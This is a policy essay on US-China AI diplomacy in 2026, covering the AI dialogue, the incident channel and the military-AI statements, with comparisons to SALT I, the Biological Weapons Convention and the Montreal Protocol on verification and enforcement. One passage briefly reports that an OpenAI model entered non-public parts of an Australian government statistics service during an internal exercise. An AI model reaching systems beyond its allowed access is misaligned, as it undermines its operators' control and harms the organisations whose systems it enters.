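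The Lima statement covers the decision to launch nuclear weapons but not the systems that warn of an attack or advise a president how to respond. A government could comply while giving a human only ten minutes to act on a machine's warning. Outsiders cannot check compliance, because no nuclear power would let a rival inspect its command systems. The statement required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning to give the decision to a machine.

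President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the first of four meetings planned for the year. They agreed to create a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and Xi promoted a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to extend the trade truce, gain time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. On this reading, China wanted a predictable relationship mainly for economic reasons rather than for AI safety.

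### The Washington dialogue and the incident channel

AI became a separate topic when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. In New York the Sunday before, American and Chinese economic officials had discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Xinhua called the consultations candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

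The two governments then published almost the same text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The governments agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and to a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both points.

The clearest difference is the name. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The difference matters little for a conversation but would matter a great deal in a treaty, because a limit on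 superintelligence in the usual sense would not cover today's systems.

Neither the US nor China has promised to slow AI development. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said he saw "no specific new AI developments" from the Trump-Xi summit (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary does not mention testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

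The incident channel could be useful even without limits on AI. In RAND's cyberattack exercise, the players' attitude toward China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. A quick and credible warning could help a government tell an accident from an attack.

The published terms do not define an incident or specify who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In a possible example from June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. If the service had been Chinese, the published terms would not have made clear whether the US should warn China.

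A government may also hesitate to send an alert, because doing so would admit a failure and might reveal what its models can do. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two governments should get used to talking before a crisis. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would be one way to do that, and would also show whether each side reports honestly.

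### What both sides confirmed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The table compares this with the other points the two governments have discussed since 2024.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Confirmed | Confirmed |
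| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits (September 2026) | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| AI in general stays under human control (November 2026) | Bessent had listed a similar aim for the dialogue | Xi called for it |
| Humans take part in major military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent described it as agreed | Not mentioned |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, and that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence". It quotes neither leader on military AI. Xi's statement is compatible with the military principle but much more general. China may have agreed to the principle in private, but the public evidence is one American official's account in a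 television interview.

Bessent also described it in two ways. According to AsiaOne, he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said that no *major* operation should begin without a human. If a general ordered a raid and drones chose their own targets during it, that would satisfy the narrower version but could violate the broader one. Neither version covers who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.

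BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader result, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent describes any such guardrails, so the claim is unconfirmed.

Whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned is also unconfirmed. When a reporter asked on 8 October when it would meet and how senior the officials would be, China's foreign ministry referred the question to another department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a session of the dialogue.

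### The Miami summit and the Manchester Compact

As of early December, Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade is likely to be the most urgent topic, because the tariff cuts still need final approval and the truce expires on 10 January 2027.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to reach a wider agreement on AI. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks would go beyond anything in the four summit declarations. The compact has no signatories yet, and Burnham has not said what would happen to a country that broke it.

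The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier developers. It also works by consensus, so Washington and Beijing each have a veto. A disclosure rule seems the most realistic part of the plan, because both governments have already accepted the idea of reporting incidents to each other.

### Controls and talks at the same time

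Washington announced its new rule on Chinese access to overseas data centres on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the rule took effect on the day the leaders met. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. China's foreign ministry responded that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The meeting went ahead, and Xinhua's account does not mention chips.

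The Cairo Review argues that American controls have blocked an international safety regime, because no such regime can work without China. The second half of the argument is sound. The first half is too strong if it means that China will not talk while controls are in force, since controls and agreements have often come close together:

| American control | Nearby agreement |
|---|---|
| Tighter chip rules, 17 October 2023 | Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later |
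| Controls on memory and chipmaking tools, 2 December 2024 | The leaders had agreed on nuclear weapons two weeks earlier |
| Rule on overseas data centres, 16 November 2026 | The leaders discussed human control of AI three days later |

These agreements were all weak, and we cannot tell from the dates whether China would have accepted stronger ones without the export controls. Still, China has usually responded to such controls by restricting its own exports. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after the American rules of December 2024. China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, not export controls.

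China's strongest economic weapon is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven of these metals. In October, ten days after Washington extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries, Beijing announced much broader controls, including case-by-case review of exports used to make advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses.

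When the two sides suspended these measures in their truce, the White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. Almost a year later, the White House was still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A licensing system lets Beijing adjust the flow without openly ending the truce.

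Rare earths have therefore helped China win the suspension of one American control, but they did not prevent the new rule in November. The two governments still disagree about whether China has done enough on shipments, even though customs officers can count them. An AI agreement could lead to similar disputes, because compliance with a limit on AI research would be much harder to measure.

No official account of the 2026 meetings reports an offer to relax chip controls in return for limits on AI. In *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026), Jerdén judges that Xi came to Washington hoping for easier access to American technology and left with a dialogue but no relief. A private offer is possible, but Bessent has described the chip restrictions as a way to keep the American lead, which he calls the best defence against dangerous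 Chinese models. A government that wants the lead for its own sake would give up the controls only in return for a very large concession.

### Why progress has been slow

Trump has said that the main thing that matters in AI is beating China, as Berkowitz notes, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. If he sees little danger, he has little reason to slow down even without a rival, so either the race with China or his view of the risks could explain his reluctance.

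Domestic politics and different beliefs about risk explain the change in Washington's attitude to AI declarations better than the race with China does. Biden and Trump both competed with China, but Biden's government signed the Seoul statement on severe risks and Trump's refused to sign the Paris text. Chinese competition became more intense when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but the Republican Party had already promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. The race may still explain why neither president accepted a binding limit on frontier AI.

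Chinese officials object mainly to being excluded, and rarely say that they cannot slow down because the Americans will not. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman calls for a fair system of AI governance centred on the United Nations and says China is ready to keep talking to Washington. China has many potential allies among the UN's developing countries, so this position serves its interests as well as its principles. It also suits a country that is behind and would gain less from a freeze.

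The United States and China have made specific promises on other subjects, so general distrust cannot fully explain why their cooperation on AI stalls. In September, China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, and each side worked on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises.

Some of the delay is ordinary. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed on the Board of Trade in May and that it first met on 13 November. An AI dialogue agreed in late September that had not met by the end of November would be no slower. Elections also favour quick results. Ng quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, as saying that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and larger purchases from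 American farmers bring Trump support at home.

Commercial lobbying has affected chip controls more clearly than safety talks. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, and the US government had already relaxed the rules on two of its chips before Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, attended the summits in Beijing and Washington. His attendance does not show what he achieved there. In September, several leaders of frontier AI companies publicly supported slowing AI development, and Trump refused. Those companies may lobby differently in private, and investors and chipmakers have their own interests, but on the public record the US government was the greater obstacle to limits on AI.

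The difficulty of checking compliance is a stronger explanation, though not for every subject. The table sorts what the two governments have agreed on by how easily each can check the other and how much strategic advantage is at stake.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Little strategic advantage at stake** | Agreed: coal purchases | Agreed: human control of nuclear weapons |
| **Much strategic advantage at stake** | Agreed for a time: suspension of new rare-earth controls and of the rule on subsidiaries | Not agreed: limits on frontier AI |

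Biden and Xi could both affirm human control of nuclear weapons, even though neither government can verify the other's compliance, because the commitment requires them to give up little. The two governments suspended valuable economic measures against each other because each could see what the other did and quickly restore its own measures. Of these three cases, only limits on frontier AI would require both sides to give up a lot and also be hard to monitor. This pattern fits a race in which reciprocity works when cheating is easy to see, and it is hard to explain by distrust alone.

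The table has only one or two cases in each cell, and the economic truce differs from an AI limit in other ways. For example, both sides were losing money every month without a truce, while the harm from an AI race may still be in the future. A better test would be an offer to limit something valuable but easy to count, such as new chips in the largest known data centres. If both governments accepted, the main obstacle to broader limits would have been the difficulty of checking compliance. If either refused even with good inspection, it would be because that government valued the lead more than the other's restraint, or did not believe the danger was serious.

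## Agreements between rivals on other dangerous technologies

Rival governments have sometimes agreed to limit technologies they valued but also feared. How well those agreements worked depended on whether members could detect violations, how much a violator could gain before the others reacted, and what a country lost by staying out.

### Missile launchers that satellites could count

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only two sites with defences against long-range missiles. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither side could start building new land-based silos after 1 July 1972. Each could finish the submarine launchers it already had under construction, but could add more only by retiring older launchers.

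Neither agreement allowed either country to send inspectors into the other. According to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, much research had gone into finding limits that each side could check from outside. Both governments relied on satellites and other intelligence, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide weapons from it. Under the treaty text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, disputes go to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission.

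Cheating would have gained either side little, because each already had more than 1,000 land-based missiles and a few extra silos would hardly have changed the balance. The other side would probably have seen them during construction, and could then have complained, built more of its own or left the agreement. When the Soviet Union did dig new silos, the United States could count them by satellite but could not immediately tell what they were for. The Soviet Union said they were for launch control, not missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists them among the alleged Soviet violations, although American officials eventually accepted the explanation.

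Detecting a violation also does not guarantee a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research group, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to challenge violations because it wants to protect negotiations.

The SALT agreement limited what satellites could count, so it missed much of what made the arsenals dangerous. Its text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles. *SALT Treaties* notes that the United States had already begun to put several warheads on one missile, and that the limits did not cover bombers. Both countries added thousands of warheads in the following years without needing more launchers.

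### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It allows peaceful research on the same organisms, so a laboratory that grows anthrax for a vaccine can look much like one that grows it for a weapon. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

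The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes set up in the early 1970s, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after scientists began defecting in 1989 and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

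The Soviet Union gained a weapon that the United States had given up in 1969, and kept it secret for well over a decade. The violation did not upset the balance of power, because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A country that had stopped AI development might have no comparable deterrent if its rival secretly continued.

Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention have failed. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and in 2001 the US government rejected the draft protocol. In December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels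 Times, 2026).

A right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but Baker and colleagues note that none has ever taken place. Governments may fear a retaliatory demand, or an inspection that finds nothing and clears a guilty country.

### Why inspections can be dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals rarely limit their weapons because inspectors who can prove a country's compliance may also learn how to attack that country. Fear of cheating is not enough to explain the rarity, according to the paper, because a country could always prove its compliance by letting in enough inspectors.

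In their model, one state can secretly try to build a weapon and the other monitors it. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. The monitoring state always learns of a success, and it detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. Let S be the value that the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war. The monitoring state can offer this as a reward and withdraw it if it discovers cheating. Let G be how much better off the cheat is with the weapon than if it were caught without one. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state keeps the agreement when

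[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. Suppose that S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, monitoring must catch at least 17 per cent of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance is 20 per cent, monitoring must catch at least 44 per cent. Faster weapons therefore need closer monitoring. Total bans do too, because a few hidden nuclear weapons matter more against a rival with none than against a rival with a hundred.

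But closer monitoring also makes an attack more tempting for the monitoring state. If any inspections that could catch more than 30 per cent of attempts to cheat would also reveal how to win a war, the two states in the example could limit the slower weapon but not the faster one. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

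Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning about his security. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

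Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies and newspapers could follow their progress. Checking limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, whom Britain refused to admit, partly because its own stocks had fallen low. The Admiralty worried about disclosure, and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

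During the Cold War, talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded after satellites improved. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles that satellites could lose track of, so it needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The final treaty allowed more limited ones. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

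The documents are strong evidence that officials worried about what inspectors would see, but weaker evidence that this worry decided the outcome. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, came to power between the two rounds of INF talks and wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending, which could also explain why the second round succeeded. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure shows how important the cases were, but not how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

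### How the ozone treaty made joining pay

No court or police force can make a country keep a treaty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore asks when countries will join and keep one out of self-interest. Each country must do better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating. His main example of success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer by restricting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals.

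The Montreal Protocol first required a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs by 1998. As substitutes improved, members agreed to phase them out completely, by the end of 1995 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. The protocol limits both production and consumption, and it defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot meet its target by closing its factories and importing the chemicals.

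Members also had to stop buying the main CFCs from most countries outside the treaty from January 1990, and all members had to stop selling to them from 1993. The treaty raised the possibility of a further ban on goods made with CFCs. This worried South Korea, whose electronics industry exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989 and used CFCs to clean components. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that Korea could probably have made all the CFCs it needed, and that early estimates put the cost of switching well above the aid it could expect. Korea joined the treaty in 1992. A year later, experts advised against banning goods made with CFCs because detecting traces of the chemicals would cost too much.

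Trade penalties alone did not persuade India and China to join, and both asked for money. Rich countries set up a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance and added $80 million to it for those two countries. Each new member then reduced the market left to outsiders, which made joining more attractive to the rest.

Barrett (2008) writes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the threat of trade restrictions was so effective that members never had to impose them. That is true of the ban on goods made with CFCs, but the ban on importing the chemicals themselves was already in force when India joined. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes India's decision to join to its shrinking export market and the promised payments.

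The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable penalty. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could avoid this by holding out for a looser target for that period or by missing that target too. Promises to do more if others did the same also failed. The European Union made one before Kyoto, and other rich countries turned it down. The AI companies that promise stronger safeguards if their competitors adopt them face the same problem, because nothing makes any of them go first.

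Even the Montreal Protocol has had cheats. Countries report their own production, and by 2010 they reported almost no new CFCs. But around 2013 the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 began to fall more slowly than expected. NOAA (2021), the American agency that helps measure CFC-11, gives the estimated emissions.

| Period | Worldwide CFC-11 emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | From eastern China |
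|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56 | 7 |
| Mid-2010s | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

Scientists announced the problem in 2018, and emissions fell sharply within a year. Researchers used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the emissions to eastern China, but UNEP, the UN's environment agency, says the source of the rest is unknown because the monitoring network had gaps. The measurements also don't show whether officials knew about the production. Whoever was responsible probably gained a cheap ingredient for insulating foam rather than power over other countries, so the ozone treaty could survive a violation that lasted for years.

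### Penalties with and without an exit

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban on non-members stopped applying to a country once it joined. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members could also exempt a non-member that met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it. A decision listed in UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* applied this rule to Colombia.

A penalty with such an exit gives the target a reason to change its behaviour. Let L be the yearly cost of the penalty and c the yearly cost of the restraint that the sender wants. If a is the chance that the penalty continues when the target refuses, and b the chance that it continues when the target agrees, restraint pays when

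(a − b)L ≥ c

Suppose the penalty would cost a country 100 and restraint would cost it 40. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country was almost certain to face the penalty if it refused to join and almost certain to avoid it if it joined, so joining would save it almost 100, more than the cost of restraint. But if a country expects a 90 per cent chance that the penalty will continue whatever it does, agreeing saves it nothing, and a harsher penalty does not change that. Such a penalty does not reward cooperation, though it can still weaken the target, which was the purpose of CoCom.

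An offer to lift restrictions in exchange for restraint also fails as an incentive if the target country can get them lifted without restraint. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China for a fee, it eased a restriction without asking for limits on AI development.

Some American technology controls have had exits of other kinds:

- In late 2022 the Commerce Department removed about two dozen Chinese organisations from its Unverified List after officials had been able to check how they used American goods. They did not have to limit their AI work.
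- The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let many countries double their chip quotas by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. It offered China no such deal.
- The rule on subsidiaries of listed companies ended temporarily in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths, not on AI.

No American chip control appears to have offered China relief in return for a stated limit on frontier AI development.

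Such an exit would be harder to design than the Montreal Protocol's. Trading CFCs with a country that was already phasing them out did little harm, but selling advanced chips to a country that has promised to stop training larger models gives it the means to break that promise quickly. Washington could reduce this danger by selling only to data centres that inspectors can visit and stopping sales if China bars the inspectors, but the chips already delivered would remain in China. Beijing would also have to believe that the next US president would honour the arrangement.

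### Which parts of AI resemble these cases

No single precedent fits AI, because an agreement could limit several things that differ in how easily a rival can check them.

| What an agreement might limit | What a rival could see | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| New advanced chips | Output of a few large factories, with access to their records | CFC production |
| Large data centres | Most sites, from satellites | Missile silos |
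| Training in a known data centre | Little without sensors or inspectors | The INF missile factory |
| Algorithms and small experiments | Very little | Biological research |

SALT I limited missile launchers, but the two superpowers put more warheads on each launcher. A limit on chips or data centres could have a similar problem, because developers would obey it and find ways to get more capable models from each chip.

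Inspectors could watch soldiers destroy a missile under the INF Treaty, but a government that deletes an AI model cannot prove that it kept no copy. An agreement could therefore limit the development of new models more reliably than it could remove existing ones.

Civilian and military uses of AI also overlap, as they did for aircraft between the world wars, when governments worried that airlines could turn passenger planes into bombers. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but this would have severely disrupted civilian life. Stopping the production of all advanced AI chips would involve a similar trade-off between easier verification and civilian use.

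The speed of AI progress makes monitoring even harder. Battleships took years to build, and scientists took about five years to find and announce the CFC-11 violation. Monitoring that slow would be useless against a secret AI project that could catch up with a paused leader within a year.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors in data centres can often replace monitoring technology that does not yet exist. That may be true, but if Coe and Vaynman are right, governments will most resist inspections at the sites where inspectors would learn the most. Commercial data centres would be the easiest place to start, particularly in a country with a free press, where rivals already know a lot. Companies would still fear for their trade secrets, as the drug companies did, and a site that also served the armed forces would be much more sensitive.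 The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave inspectors wide access to civilian plants but left military bases unmonitored. The same compromise for AI would leave a large gap if an army could train frontier models at its own sites.

A device that reports only whether a data centre has broken the rules would ease this conflict, much as the sensor at the missile factory did, but both sides would need to be able to measure compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check, while no accepted test can establish in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

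### Whether the successes were easy cases

Successful treaties are a biased sample, because governments sign the agreements they find easiest to keep. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett accepts that ozone was an unusually favourable case. The damage was large, replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the substitutes. DuPont, the largest American producer, had announced a year before the treaty that substitutes could be ready within five years.

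Weapons agreements have a similar bias. The United States had already decided it could do without biological weapons when it signed the convention, and SALT I left both sides free to build the warheads they wanted. Governments may also want an agreement for reasons other than safety. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration sought military advantage as well as stability from the ABM Treaty, and Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance over everyone else. The National Institute for Public Policy draws the most pessimistic conclusion, that hostile states will not give up the capabilities they most need.

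Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared estimates of CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Montreal Protocol had a real effect. Earlier studies had found that it only recorded what countries would have done anyway. OECD consumption figures are consistent with Swanson and Mason's conclusion. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons fell by 88 per cent in the European Union, while it rose by 95 per cent in China and 193 per cent in India, which did not yet have to cut theirs. These figures do not prove that the protocol made the difference, because rich countries might have cut more anyway, since they could afford to and their voters were worried.

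Battleships are a better answer to the objection. Most admirals still considered them the core of a navy in 1922, yet the great powers limited them for more than a decade, until Japan and Germany abandoned the treaties. The powers had a strong financial reason to stop building, and nobody could complete a battleship in secret. The Soviet Union also still wanted the weapons it had promised to give up in the Biological Weapons Convention, but it was able to keep making those secretly.

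Both governments still want frontier AI, so these two cases are a fairer comparison than ozone. They suggest that an AI agreement should first cover new chips and the largest data centres, where violations would be hardest to hide.
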